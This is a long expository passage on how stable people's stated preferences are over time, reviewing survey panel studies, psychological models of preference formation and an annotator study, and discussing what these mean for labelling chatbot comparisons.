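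Kiley and Vaisey give an example from a question on whether abortion should be legal after rape. Of the 2,259 people who answered three times, 257 switched between the first two waves. A person with a settled view says "yes" with the same probability at every wave, so she is as likely to switch from yes to no as from no to yes, and her third answer is as likely to match her first as her second. If all 257 had settled views, half of them should therefore keep their new answer at wave 3. But 147 (57%) kept it, about 18 more than expected.

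Kiley and Vaisey treat these 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, as the ones who made a lasting change, but the true number is probably higher. Someone who has really changed keeps the new answer every time instead of half the time, and so adds only half a person to the surplus. A surplus of 18 therefore requires about 37 lasting changers, or 1.6% of the sample.

Across 183 questions from the 2006–2014 panels, 75 (about 40%) showed no evidence of updating, and most values of φ were between 0.5 and 0.6. By Kiley and Vaisey's count, lasting change affected less than 1% of the sample on most questions and never more than 5%. The abortion example suggests doubling those figures, but lasting change would still be rare.

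Among the exceptions, changes in church attendance, party membership and gun ownership tended to last, perhaps because joining a congregation or buying a gun helps to sustain the new habit. Answers to all six questions about gay rights also showed updating, during a period when many politicians changed their position. Updating differed by age on 22 questions, and younger people updated more on 14 of them. For political views on a liberal–conservative scale, evidence of updating disappeared after the age of 30.

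The test misses change when everybody moves in the same direction, because the constant α absorbs it and φ stays the same. A few people making very large changes can raise φ even when most people's changes are small and temporary. The test can't distinguish people who change their minds between every pair of waves from settled people who answer carelessly. People with no view who respond at random would also produce a φ of 0.5, though with a β near zero.

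### Comparing whole models

*A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data* (Vaisey and Kiley, 2021) replaces the prediction of the third answer with a structural equation model fitted to the averages, variances and correlations of all three waves at once. This makes it possible to use people who gave the same answer twice and then a different one, who contribute little to the φ test. If preferences are settled, people are equally likely to stray from their usual answer at any wave, whereas if changes last, the middle answer should be the most typical of the three because it is close in time to both of the others.

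Vaisey and Kiley fitted six models to each question. Two included only a settled level for each person, with or without a shift in the average. The other four were updating models, which allowed each answer to carry over into the next. Some of these also included a settled level, so a result in favour of updating means that some changes lasted, but does not rule out that most people were settled. They chose between the models using a score that rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters.

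The analysis covered 183 questions and treated each of three panels separately, giving 536 combinations of question and panel. A settled model did better in 71% of them and an updating model in 16%, while the rest were too close to call. The settled model did better in all three panels for 69 questions, and the updating model for only three: reading a newspaper, having a gun at home and going to a bar. An even simpler model, in which neither individuals nor the average changed, fitted acceptably in 83% of the combinations.

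The 71% favoring settled preferences is higher than the 40% of questions in the earlier paper partly because the methods differ. In the earlier paper, Kiley and Vaisey pooled the panels, so change in any one of them could count as updating for the whole question. Separate panels also contain fewer people, which makes rare changes harder to detect, and the simpler settled model then tends to score better. Vaisey and Kiley acknowledge that neither method can estimate what share of people changed.

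These questions also concern abortion, religion, trust and other matters that most adults have had years to think about. People have had much less time to decide how they want a chatbot to write, so 71% would be a poor guess for the share of settled preferences in a dataset of chatbot comparisons.

### Small changes over longer periods

Four years is a short time to look for changes of this kind. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) uses 428 measures of attitudes, values and similar traits from six panel studies in five countries, which followed people for much longer. Earlier research on long-running panels had found that people's attitudes and values change after major life transitions. The 2023 paper adds strong evidence of lasting change over people's lives, which depends partly on their earlier experiences. But these changes are small compared with the stable differences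 between people, and answers also fluctuate substantially from year to year.

The two sets of results conflict less than they seem to. If 1.6% of people make a lasting change every two years, as in the abortion example, and everyone is equally likely to change, about 15% will have changed at least once after 20 years. Change this slow would be hard to detect in a four-year panel.

Kiley returned to the disagreement in *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* and attributed it to asking whether people change instead of how much. The paper proposes measuring the share of systematic variance that comes from change within people. Suppose a set of ratings has a variance of 10 units, of which 2 are noise, 7 are stable differences between people and 1 comes from people changing. Without the noise, 8 units of systematic variance remain, and change accounts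 for 1 of them, or 12.5%. Across 609 questions from seven surveys in five countries, change within people was common but generally small. It was less common among American college graduates than among people without a degree.

This quantity is more useful to a developer than knowing which model fits better. Change might explain 2% of the systematic variance in one region and 40% in another. Both regions could count as "updating", but old labels would remain useful for much longer in the first.

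### Letting part of a preference change

Studies with many different gaps between waves make it possible to drop Heise's assumption that the whole preference can drift. The meta-analytic stability and change model (MASC), which the psychologists Ivana Anusic and Ulrich Schimmack introduced in 2016, divides the reliable part of an answer into a portion that can change and a portion that can't. Rearranged slightly, its formula for the correlation between answers t years apart is:

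correlation = reliability × [1 − change × (1 − stabilityᵗ)]

"Change" is the share of reliable variance that comes from changing influences, and "stability" is how strongly those influences persist from one year to the next. With no gap between waves, the correlation between two measurements equals the reliability. As the gap grows, the correlation falls towards reliability × (1 − change) and then levels off. Under Heise's assumptions and a steady rate of change, it instead keeps falling towards zero.

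The ratings with a reliability of 0.8, half of whose reliable variance could change, fit this formula with a change of 0.5 and a yearly stability of 0.5. If the waves are a year apart, Heise's formula fits the same three-wave data equally well, but the two make very different predictions for longer gaps:

| Years between answers | Half the reliable variance can change | All of it can change |
|---|---|---|
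| 1 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 0.42 |
| 5 | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.40 | 0.12 |

The models' predictions begin to differ at three years, though the difference of 0.03 would be visible only in a very large sample. By ten years the difference is obvious. For a developer, one model implies that people keep a recognisable core of preferences, while the other implies that their old labels eventually become useless.

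Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity*, applied MASC to people's willingness to take risks. They collected 358 measures covering 579,114 respondents and calculated 74,264 retest correlations over gaps of up to 20 years. Propensity measures recorded how willing people said they were to take risks, frequency measures recorded how often they reported doing risky things such as smoking, and behaviour measures recorded their choices between gambles or their performance on similar tasks.

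| Type of measure | Reliability | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Propensity | 0.61 | 0.52–0.70 |
| Frequency | 0.60 | 0.42–0.78 |
| Behaviour | 0.25 | 0.17–0.34 |

A behavioural task with a reliability of 0.25 would have a retest correlation of only 0.25 even if nobody's preference ever changed. Someone who saw only that correlation might conclude that people's appetite for risk is highly unstable. Choosing between two chatbot answers is more like doing a behavioural task than describing oneself in general terms, so the same caution probably applies to preference labels. But reliability, like the intraclass correlation, can also be low because there was little variation to measure, in this case because the task leads most people to respond in a similar way.

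Bagaïni and colleagues present their estimates of change only in a chart, and describe the patterns as comparable across the three types of measure, with some change but also long-term stability. So the behavioural tasks differ from the self-reports mainly in how much error they contain. An earlier version of the analysis, in Bagaïni (2023), *Measuring Risk Preference*, did find differences between topics, with smoking and drinking relatively stable and violence and law-breaking more prone to change. Retest correlations for propensity also varied with age, peaking in middle age.

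The three types of measure also probably don't all capture the same preference, since propensity and behavioural measures correlated at only 0.15 on average. A person who says she likes risk but repeatedly refuses risky gambles could be stable on both measures. A developer who asks people to describe the answers they like, and later has them choose between actual answers, could easily mistake this kind of disagreement for change.

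### Temporary states and random error

Researchers can't tell from waves a year apart whether an unusual answer came from a bad mood or a slip of the finger. To separate temporary states like mood from random error, as latent state–trait theory does, they need several measurements on each occasion. Two answers a person gives on the same day share both her trait and her state, while answers from days far enough apart for the state to have passed share only the trait.

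Suppose several equally good questions measure the same preference, and answers to different questions correlate at 0.8 on the same day and 0.5 on different days. The trait then accounts for 50% of the variance, temporary states for another 30%, and random error for the remaining 20%. Psychologists call the 50% "consistency" and the 30% "occasion specificity", and their sum, 80%, is the reliability. If a survey asked only one of these questions at three widely spaced waves, every correlation between waves would be 0.5, and Heise's formula would give a reliability of 0.5 and perfect stability. The stability estimate would be correct, but most of the apparent 50% error would come from temporary states such as mood, tiredness and circumstances.

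In *Beyond Fixed Psychological Personas*, Harry, Ngong and colleagues (2026) applied the theory to Reddit posts. They took three posts by each of 1,667 people, each post from a different community, and had a language model fill in psychological questionnaires as though it were the posts' author. The scores covered 26 dimensions of personality, values, motivation and attitudes to risk. Differences within people accounted for 72–74% of the variance, and differences between people for the rest. Harry and colleagues conclude that a person's current state matters more than their traits.

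That conclusion is too strong, because the 72–74% includes measurement error. Harry and colleagues estimate state and error together and call the total "occasion specificity", a term that normally excludes error. They had only one post per person in each community, so they couldn't separate the two. *Personas Are Not People* (Harry and Feng, 2026), a later paper with the same first author, describes the figure as obtained "without removing measurement noise".

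Harry and colleagues give reasons to think the variation is more than noise. The result was almost the same for all 26 dimensions and for two methods of extracting information from the posts, one using word lists and the other a language model. Subtracting each community's average score barely changed it, so differences in style between communities can't be the main explanation. But the same language model answered the questionnaires throughout, and its errors could well be similar in size across dimensions.

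A more serious problem is that the two methods' scores for the same trait had an average correlation of only 0.06. If both methods measured the same thing with independent errors and equal reliability, only about 6% of the variance in either method's scores would reflect what they measure. Their overall profiles of a post were much more similar, with an average correlation of 0.71, and Harry and colleagues argue that the methods therefore capture the same traits on different scales. But a difference in scale alone would not lower a correlation, and two methods can produce similar profiles simply because both tend to score some dimensions higher than others for everyone. The study shows that scores from single posts vary a lot within people, but how much of that variation comes from their changing states is still unknown.

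### From a population to one person

Nearly all of these estimates come from comparing people with one another. Heise's method needs correlations across a sample, and one person surveyed in three waves gives only three answers. A stable group can also contain unstable individuals. *Temporal stability of risk preference measures* reports a laboratory experiment in which the measures were remarkably stable for the group as a whole but unstable for its members.

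More frequent measurement can reveal changes that widely spaced waves miss. *Time-varying risk and time preferences* (2022) measured the preferences of 2,266 people every day during 2020. Comparisons between whole waves suggested stability, but people's patience and aversion to risk changed from day to day, partly with the number of new COVID-19 patients in hospital.

Population results still give a starting point for judging one person. Take someone who switched her answer to the abortion question at wave 2 and kept the new answer at wave 3. Of the 147 people with this record, about 37 had made a lasting change and the other 110 would have kept the new answer by chance, so the probability that her change is lasting is only about 25%. If she gives the new answer again at a fourth wave, the probability rises to 40% at most, because we would expect at least half of the 110 to do the same.

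To learn more from her own answers, a developer would have to question her on many occasions, with several different comparisons from the same region each time. Disagreement among comparisons on the same day, after allowing for differences between the comparisons themselves, gives an estimate of random error. Changes from one day to the next that soon disappear point to temporary states. If her preference itself is moving, her scores should grow further apart as the time between them increases. In the simplest case, where the preference takes an independent random step each week, the average squared difference between two scores k weeks apart is:

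2 × noise + k × volatility

Noise is the variance of a single score around the preference, including any states that pass within a week, and volatility is the variance of the preference's change from one week to the next. If the average squared difference between two scores is 2.1 when they are one week apart and 3.0 when they are ten weeks apart, volatility is (3.0 − 2.1)/9, or 0.1, and noise is (2.1 − 0.1)/2, or 1.0. If the preference were settled, the average squared difference would be the same for both gaps.

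A year of weekly sessions contains only five separate ten-week gaps. An average of five squared differences has a standard error of about 60% of its value, so the woman's 3.0 could easily have been 2.1. Overlapping gaps add some information, but most annotators won't answer questions every week for a year. A developer would therefore have to start from the volatility typical of other people in the same region and adjust it gradually using the woman's own record, as with repeat agreement.

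## How a preference forms and what that looks like in data

The volatility formula assumes that a preference's weekly changes stay the same size on average. That fits a preference that drifts, but someone who is still working out what she likes should change her mind a lot at first and less as she gains experience. Researchers have argued since the 1960s over whether inconsistent answers come from this kind of learning, from bad questions or from having no preference at all.

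### Four accounts of inconsistent answers

In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that Americans who answered the same policy questions several times over four years often changed sides, and that on some questions their answers looked almost random. He concluded that many of the answers were non-attitudes. For one question, he divided people into those whose opinions never changed and those who answered as if at random. Ghafouri and colleagues add that survey results change greatly when people can say "I don't know", and that even sophisticated people may have no stable opinion on something they have never considered.

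Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that vague questions were producing random errors in people's answers. After correcting for these errors, he found that people's underlying attitudes were highly stable. The errors were also only weakly related to people's education or interest in politics, which is hard to explain if the errors came mainly from people without opinions.

Three survey waves can't settle this dispute. If 36% of people have fixed opinions and the rest toss a coin each time, 52% will give the same answer in all three waves. The figure is also 52% if each person has a steady leaning and answers in line with it 80% of the time. A fourth wave helps, because 24% of people would split their answers two and two in the first case, but only 15% in the second.

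Slovic (1995), in *The Construction of Preference*, argues that people often build a preference while they are answering, out of whatever the question makes prominent. The article begins with an old joke about a baseball umpire who says of the pitches, "They ain't nothing till I call them." The best-known evidence comes from a Las Vegas casino, where gamblers considered two bets:

- The safer bet gave an 11/12 chance of winning 12 chips and a 1/12 chance of losing 24.
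- The riskier bet gave a 2/12 chance of winning 79 chips and a 10/12 chance of losing 5.

Both bets are worth 9 chips on average, and people chose them about equally often. But when asked for the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, 87% of those who had chosen the safer bet put a higher price on the riskier one. About 88% of all the gamblers did the same, so knowing which bet someone had chosen barely helped predict their prices. Slovic's explanation is that people setting a price start from the amount they could win and adjust it too little, whereas people choosing between bets focus more on the probabilities. In another experiment, these reversals fell from 41% to 24% when the prizes were non-cash items such as dinners and cinema passes instead of money.

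Random error can't explain this pattern, because roughly one in ten of the people who chose the riskier bet made the opposite reversal. A repeat test could also miss it, because someone might choose the safer bet every time and price the riskier one higher every time, just as an annotator might consistently favour one chatbot answer in comparisons and another in ratings.

Sher, McKenzie and colleagues reply that some context effects are reasonable, because the way a question is asked gives people information they are right to use. *Preference construction and preference stability* (2008) points out that constructed preferences can also be stable. A person who builds her answer from the same considerations each time will keep reaching the same answer.

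In 1979, the economist Charles Plott and a colleague designed experiments to discredit the psychologists' findings on these reversals, but the reversals persisted. Two teams eliminated them in the 1990s, using markets with repetition, feedback and harsh penalties for inconsistency. This fits Plott's 1996 proposal that people have underlying preferences but must discover them through experience. The evidence is not conclusive, because people can also learn from penalties to keep their answers consistent without learning what they like.

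Delaney, Jacobson and Moenig (2019), in *Preference Discovery*, simulated this process with 646 people who spent a budget on bread and fictional fruits over 10 or 20 rounds. Bread was always worth 65 points. Each fruit had a fixed value between 50 and 80, but participants saw only a rough guess of it until they bought that fruit. Most choice reversals came in the early rounds, and people gradually stopped trying new fruits. Buying a fruit corrected a guess that was too high, but a guess that was too low put people off buying, so they never tried some of the good fruits. A person's choices can therefore become stable before she has found what she would like best. Because the experimenters assigned the values, the results show what discovery would look like, but not whether real tastes exist before people discover them.

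In 1977 George Stigler and Gary Becker went further and argued that economists should treat tastes as fixed. In their view, people who listen to a lot of music learn to get more out of it and so listen more, but their taste hasn't changed. Similarly, the woman who took up running might come to prefer detailed plans because she has learned how to use them. This account is hard to refute, since unobserved experience can explain almost any change. It does give developers a reason to record how much experience an annotator has had with a type of answer, as well as the date of each label.

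### What makes a preference settle

*Constructing Stable Preferences* (Hoeffler and Ariely, 1999) tested which kinds of experience make preferences stable. The experiment used unpleasant noises because people had no prior preferences about them. The noises differed in loudness, length and the number of points that listeners earned towards their pay. In the first stage, 84 students encountered 20 noises or pairs of noises in one of four ways. Some only read descriptions, some also heard the noises, some made easy choices in which one option was plainly worse, and some made hard choices, such as between a louder noise and a longer one. Everyone then made 45 hard choices and finally scored the ten noises by dividing 100 points among them. The researchers counted a violation whenever a student had chosen a noise that she later scored below the alternative.

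Hoeffler and Ariely conclude that hard choices stabilise preferences fastest. The evidence is weak, because none of the planned comparisons between groups showed a significant difference in total violations. Violations fell significantly during the 45 choices in every group except the one that started with hard choices. Among students who started by hearing the noises, they fell from 35% to 21%. Students who started with easy choices were also more confident in their preferences than those who started with hard ones, so confidence may be a poor guide to stability.

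Even the fall in violations has another possible explanation. The students scored the noises right after their last choices, so if a student's taste were drifting at random, her late choices would still match her scores better than her early choices would. Having the students score the noises again a week later would have helped rule this out.

In a second experiment, 182 students either chose between two products or just read about them, then said how important each attribute was and how sure they were. The choosers gave narrower ranges. The paper reports a p-value of 0.055, but its F statistic corresponds to about 0.11. In a third experiment, 39 students made 12 choices, each among three microwave ovens, and then rated all the ovens. They became faster and surer of what mattered to them, and violations fell from 60% in the first half to 49% in the second. Random choices among three ovens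 would produce violations about 67% of the time, so these preferences were still far from settled.

Hoeffler and Ariely also distinguish this kind of consolidation from acquiring a taste. People who consolidate a preference become more certain of which trade-off suits them, while acquiring a taste changes that trade-off, as when people who start with sweet, light beers later come to like bitter ones.

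A preference can also look stable in one setting and fail to carry over to another. Amir and Levav studied this in 2008 with decoys, which are options that make a similar option look better. If laptop A has more memory and laptop B has a faster processor, adding a laptop with A's memory and a slower processor than A's makes more people choose A. Amir and Levav had people learn their preferences from choices like these, then gave them a new set with an option between A and B. *Asymmetric dominance and the stability of constructed preferences* (Shen and Liu, 2016) reports that these people were less certain how they valued the attributes and more likely to choose the middle option. They had learned to look for the option that beat the decoy, which doesn't require deciding how much speed to give up for memory.

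In Shen and Liu's first experiment, people chose products in six categories, some from sets with decoys and others from sets without. After a five-minute break, they chose from sets with a middle option. Those who had seen decoys picked the middle option 31% of the time, compared with 47% for those who had not and 49% for a control group that had made no earlier choices. This suggests that the decoys helped people work out what they wanted.

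The second experiment, which had 181 participants and used laptops adapted from Amir and Levav, supports this less well than it seems to. The two groups chose the middle option almost equally often (44% with decoys, 45% without). Shen and Liu found a difference only when they compared people who had chosen option A the same number of times, but the decoys had raised that number. Someone who picked A four times with decoys probably likes it less than someone who picked it four times without them, so the two aren't comparable.

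The conflict between the two papers is unresolved, but both raise a problem for repeat tests. An annotator who has learned a cue from one set of comparisons will pass a test that repeats those comparisons. A developer should also ask her about new pairs that involve the same trade-off and check whether her earlier choices predict her new answers.

### When choosing changes the preference

Making a choice can also change the preference it is supposed to reveal. Simon, Krawczyk and Holyoak (2004), in *Construction of Preferences by Constraint Satisfaction*, asked people to choose between two job offers and measured how much they liked each feature before, during and after the decision. As people made up their minds, their ratings rose for the features of the job they would choose and fell for those of the other job. If the woman chooses a long answer partly for its week-by-week plan, she may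 therefore value such plans more after the comparison than before it.

How long these shifts last is unclear. *The transience of constructed preferences* (Simon et al., 2008) found that they receded within minutes, but other researchers have reported effects of choice that lasted for years.

Researchers also dispute whether the effect is real in the most common type of experiment. Since the 1950s, psychologists have asked people to rate some items, choose between two that they rated equally, and rate them again. The chosen item's rating usually rises and the rejected item's rating falls. In 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen showed that this can happen even if nobody's preference changes. Suppose a woman truly values two songs at 7 and 5, but random error leads her to rate both at 6. She will probably choose the song she values at 7. When she rates the songs again, her ratings will on average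 be 7 and 5, so choosing will seem to have pushed them two points apart.

People's second ratings tend to agree with their choices even if choosing didn't change their preferences, so experiments need a control group that gives both ratings before choosing. If the control group's ratings spread apart by the same amount, choosing had no effect. A 2021 meta-analysis by Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman combined experiments that avoid this problem and still found that choice changes preferences. A developer who wants to measure this effect in annotators needs the same kind of control.

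### A person learning her own taste

A simple model shows how a forming preference should move. Suppose the woman has a fixed taste for training plans but doesn't know what it is. Her initial guess has a variance of 1. Each plan she tries gives her an impression of her taste with an error variance of 4, since a plan may be badly written or she may try it in a bad week. If she combines these impressions in the best possible way, each one adds 1/4 to the precision of her guess, which is 1 divided by its variance. This gives:

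uncertainty after n experiences = 1 / (1 + n/4)

Her uncertainty falls from 1 to 0.5 after 4 experiences and to 0.25 after 12. The first impression moves her guess a fifth of the way towards it, while the thirteenth moves it a seventeenth. The average squared change in her guess over any period equals the fall in her uncertainty, so it is 0.5 over the first four experiences.

The figures below compare this with steady drift, in which the preference changes by a random step with a variance of 1/16 at each experience, and with noise around a settled preference. Each figure is the average squared change in the preference itself, excluding the random variation in her answers.

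| Experiences | Forming | Steady drift | Noise only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 4 to 8 | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 to 12 | 0.08 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 to 12 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0 |

Steps shrink when a preference is forming, stay the same size under steady drift and add up to no lasting change under noise. The bottom row shows that a developer has to measure between the first and last answers, because those two alone cannot distinguish forming from drift. If the woman's taste is also drifting while she learns about it, her steps will shrink at first and then level off.

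Noise makes this pattern hard to see. If each score has a noise variance of 1, every figure in the table rises by 2, so a forming preference gives 2.50 over the first four experiences and 2.08 over the last four. Separating these figures by two standard errors would take nearly 500 people. If each person answered ten comparisons on each occasion, and this cut the noise variance to 0.1, fewer than 30 people would be enough. So asking more questions per session is usually better than recruiting more people, though extra questions won't remove the effect of a mood that influences all of that day's answers.

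The timing and direction of changes can also help distinguish learning from other shifts in preference. In the model, the woman learns only from trying plans, so six months without a chatbot should leave her preference where it was, while drift from other causes would continue. If people's initial guesses are right on average, changes from learning are as likely to go up as down. An acquired taste, like that for bitter beer, would instead move most people in the same direction.

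### Other reasons answers become steadier

Steps can shrink because an annotator is tired, not only because she is learning. She may start choosing the longer answer every time, which makes her choices more consistent but less informative. Fatigue is one possible reason some participants in Keswani and colleagues' study came to rely on fewer features. A developer could test such people again after a rest, when a habit caused by fatigue should weaken.

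People can also settle near an arbitrary starting point. *Preference Change Through Choice* (Johansson, Hall and Chater, 2011) describes research in which thinking about the digits of their social security number led people to offer very different amounts for a bottle of wine. People's later choices can stay consistent with such an anchor, a pattern called "coherent arbitrariness".

The learning model suggests a test for this. After n experiences, the weight the woman gives her starting guess is also 1/(1 + n/4), so it falls to 50% after 4 experiences, 25% after 12 and 10% after 36. A developer could randomly assign annotators to see either very detailed or very brief answers first. If the two groups' preferences converge at about this rate, the annotators are learning. If each group becomes more consistent while the gap between them stays the same, they have probably anchored on what they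 saw first.

Repeated exposure can produce a similar pattern. Curmei, Haupt and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Psychologically-Grounded Dynamic Preference Models*, turned three psychological effects into equations for use in recommendation systems. The simplest is mere exposure, the tendency to like things more as they become familiar:

new preference = old preference + γ × (content shown − old preference)

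γ is the fraction of the remaining distance to the shown content that the preference moves with each exposure. If γ is 0.1 and a person keeps seeing the same kind of content, her preference covers about half the distance in seven exposures, with each step 10% smaller than the last. The preference moves towards whatever the system shows, even if she doesn't enjoy it. This resembles learning, but someone who is learning about a style she dislikes should come to choose it less. In one experiment that Curmei and colleagues review, each extra exposure to a product's shape raised its attractiveness by 0.2 points on a seven-point scale, but only by 0.03 when the display drew attention to how unfamiliar the product was.

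Their model of hedonic adaptation has the same form but replaces the content shown with a fixed personal baseline, so any change eventually fades. Enjoyment can fall quickly with repetition. Listeners' ratings of a song dropped 15 points out of 100 between ten seconds and one minute in, and ratings of paintings fell about 12 points over three short viewings. An annotator who has just read 30 cheerful chatbot answers may therefore rate the next one lower without having a lasting dislike of cheerfulness. A developer could spread similar answers across a session and ask again on another day.

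In the third equation, for operant conditioning, preferences shift towards content that is better than the person expected and away from content that is worse. In simulations, always showing the user's apparent favourite made her preferences swing. She liked the content more and more until her expectations caught up, and then a slight disappointment started a decline that ended in boredom. Curmei and colleagues know of no psychological evidence for such swings, which may come from a flaw in their equation. They did not fit any of the models to real users. They also assume that people already have preferences about content they have never seen, so the equations describe how existing preferences change but not how new ones begin.

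### Helping someone who is still learning

If people learn what they like from experience, a system that learns from their choices gets its information second-hand. *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit* (Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2019) studies this problem with a person, a robot and a row of slot machines whose payouts are unknown. In each round, the person suggests a machine, and the robot pulls that one or another. The person then sees the payout, but the robot sees only her suggestions and its own pulls. Similarly, a developer sees which answer an annotator chose but not how much it helped her.

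If the person already knows which machine is best and suggests it more often than any other, the robot can simply pull whichever machine she has suggested most often. It will make only a limited number of mistakes, however long the game lasts. If she is still learning, the same approach can fail permanently. Suppose she always suggests the machine with the best average payout so far, and the better of two machines happens to pay badly at first. She switches to the other, the robot follows her suggestions, and neither of them ever tries the better machine again.

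The robot can avoid this if she suggests the machine that has paid best so far more often than she suggests any other. It then has to keep trying every machine occasionally, but less often over time, and otherwise pull the one she suggests most. This gives her experience she would not have sought out, and she eventually suggests the best machine most often. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be to show the woman an occasional short answer even after she has chosen several long ones.

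Chan and colleagues also found that a person who does better alone is not always a better partner for a robot. Someone who stays with a machine after a win and switches after a loss does poorly alone, because she abandons even the best machine whenever it fails to pay. But a robot that knows her rule can tell from each suggestion whether the last pull paid out, and keep the full record she ignores. In simulations with four machines and 50 rounds, this pair fell 3.5 points short of what the best machine would have earned on average, compared with 3.2 points for the Gittins index, the best strategy for a person playing alone.

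The Gittins player did 0.7 points worse with the robot's help than alone. The robot could have avoided this by copying her, so the loss reflects imperfect training, but she had little room to improve anyway. Other players are harder to help because their choices are more random, which hides what they have experienced. A player who picked each machine in proportion to its chance of being the best gained only 0.6 points from help, compared with 3.75 for the player who switched after losses. Across 12 strategies, pairs tended to lose less when the player's first five suggestions revealed more about the best machine (a correlation of −0.82).

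An annotator who switches after every disappointment would have low repeat agreement, and a developer might discard her labels as noise. Her switches could still be very informative, but to use them the developer would need to know which answers she had tried in between and how she learns. One type of learner scored 2.1 points higher with the robot's help than alone when the robot modelled the learner correctly, but about 4 points lower than alone when it wrongly assumed that players already knew what they wanted. All the players in these experiments were simulated, so we can't tell from the results which of these strategies real annotators' behaviour resembles.

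## Comparing preference models fitted to the same person at different times

A repeat test uses only the questions that a person answers twice, while fitting a separate model to each session uses all her answers. Suppose the woman from the running example compares 60 pairs of chatbot answers in March and 60 different pairs in June. A developer can fit a Bradley–Terry model to each set, with a weight for every feature that might affect her choices, such as length or warmth. The developer can then compare the weights, or have both models predict her choices on thousands of new pairs and count how often the predictions match. The weights could show how her preferences changed, for example that length now matters half as much to her. But 60 answers are few and some are noise, so the two models will differ even if her preferences haven't changed.

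### Four measures of change

The largest study of this kind is Keswani and colleagues' work on kidney allocation. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, and 404 of those gave valid answers in at least three sessions. The analysis covers these 404, of whom 132 completed all five sessions. Sessions took about 22 minutes and were about 45 hours apart on average.

In each session, participants made 60 comparisons between two hypothetical patients. Eight features described each patient: dependants, years of life gained, drinks per day, violent crimes, obesity, working hours after the transplant, years on the waiting list and the chance of rejecting the kidney. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session. In two of these, seven features favoured one patient and the eighth favoured the other. In another two, two features favoured each patient and the rest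 were equal, and in the last two, four features favoured each patient.

Response stability comes from the repeated comparisons:

response stability = times the person made her usual choice / times she saw the comparison

A participant's usual choice is the one she made at least half the time. On average, participants departed from it in 6–20% of their answers, depending on the comparison. Two answers to the same question differ more often than that. For example, someone who departs from her usual choice 20% of the time gives two different answers 32% of the time.

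Model stability compares sessions. Keswani and colleagues fitted a logistic model to each person's 60 answers in a session, then had the models from two sessions predict the same 10,000 random comparisons:

model stability = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

This has the same form as Cohen's kappa. If two models agree on 85% of the comparisons and would agree on 50% by chance, model stability is 0.7.

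The other two measures use the importance of each feature in a session's model. The researchers estimated this with Shapley values, which divide the credit for a prediction among the features. Model shift adds up the changes from one session to the next:

model shift up to session j = sum of the squared distances between the importances in consecutive sessions, from session 1 to session j

Model entropy measures how many features a person seems to use:

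model entropy = −Σ share × ln(share)

A feature's share is its fraction of the total importance. Entropy is 0 if one feature has all the importance and 2.08 (ln 8) if all eight are equally important.

Model stability was lower for sessions further apart, though the correlation was weak (−0.12). Keswani and colleagues then split the participants at the median of response stability and at the median of model stability, added up over consecutive sessions. This gave four groups:

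| Answers | Models | People | Entropy over the sessions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | Fell (r = −0.23) |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | Fell (r = −0.19) |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | No clear change (r = −0.08) |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | Highest of all, and stayed high |

Keswani and colleagues think the people with stable answers came to rely more on the feature that mattered most to them, the third group wavered without changing how they decided, and the fourth kept changing how much weight they gave each feature.

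The groups also differed in how well AI models could predict their answers. Bradley–Terry neural networks, each trained on one person's answers, had an error rate 0.16 higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. For a GPT-2 model fine-tuned on everybody's answers, the gap was only 0.05, but this model did worse than the personal ones in every group.

### Two models of an unchanged preference

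Response stability makes people look steadier than they are, because the formula counts whichever answer happens to be more common. Ten coin tosses rarely split evenly, and the more common side comes up 6.2 times on average. Someone who answers at random therefore scores about 62%, not 50%, on a comparison they see ten times. Someone who answers at random but leaves after three sessions sees it only six times and scores about 66%.

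On model stability, chance works in the opposite direction. A logistic model's predictions depend on the ratios between its weights, which one can picture as the direction of an arrow. If the features vary independently on similar scales, two models whose arrows point 18° apart disagree on about 18/180, or 10%, of comparisons. With only 60 noisy answers per session, each arrow misses its target by a fair amount. Standard large-sample formulas give a rough idea of the effect for eight features and a person whose true weights never change:

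| Best possible accuracy in predicting her answers | Agreement between two session models | Model stability |
|---|---|---|
| 87% | 88% | 0.75 |
| 78% | 82% | 0.63 |

Neither of these people has changed, yet both score well below 1, and the one with noisier answers scores lower. Noise therefore reduces both response stability and model stability. This could explain much of the 0.65 correlation between the two measures in the kidney study, and why so few people were in the two mixed groups.

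The split by model stability has another problem. The published formula adds a term for each pair of consecutive sessions, so a person with a stability of 0.7 throughout scores 2.8 after five sessions but only 1.4 after three. If the researchers applied the formula as printed, some people count as unstable only because they left early. Averaging the terms instead of adding them would avoid this.

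Model shift can only rise, because it is a running total of squared distances. Noise adds about the same amount at each step, so after four steps the model shift of someone whose preferences haven't changed is about four times what it was after one. Keswani and colleagues cite the strong rise in the least stable group (r = 0.74) as a sign that these people kept changing their priorities, but model shift would have risen even if they hadn't. It would be more useful to measure the distance from the first session's importances to each later session's, which grows if preferences drift but stays level if the only differences are noise.

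Noise also raises entropy. If someone answered by flipping a coin, their fitted weights would be random, and eight random weights have an entropy of about 1.8, close to the maximum. So the high entropy of the least stable group may mean that these people weighed many features, or that they answered carelessly. They did take less time over each comparison than the people whose answers varied but whose models were stable.

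Keswani and colleagues argue that the changed answers are not just random noise, because they were more common when a person found the comparison difficult, used more features or took longer. But the Bradley–Terry model predicts more reversals on difficult comparisons from noise alone, since the gap between the two options' values is small. The measure of difficulty strengthens this link because it uses weights fitted to each person's own answers. Noisy answers produce small weights, so every comparison looks difficult for a careless person.

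The error-rate gap of 0.16 is a real difference in how predictable people were, which matters for modeling them, but it isn't evidence that they changed. If one person makes her usual choice 95% of the time and another makes his 79% of the time, even perfect models of them will be wrong 5% and 21% of the time, which is also a gap of 0.16.

### A baseline without slips

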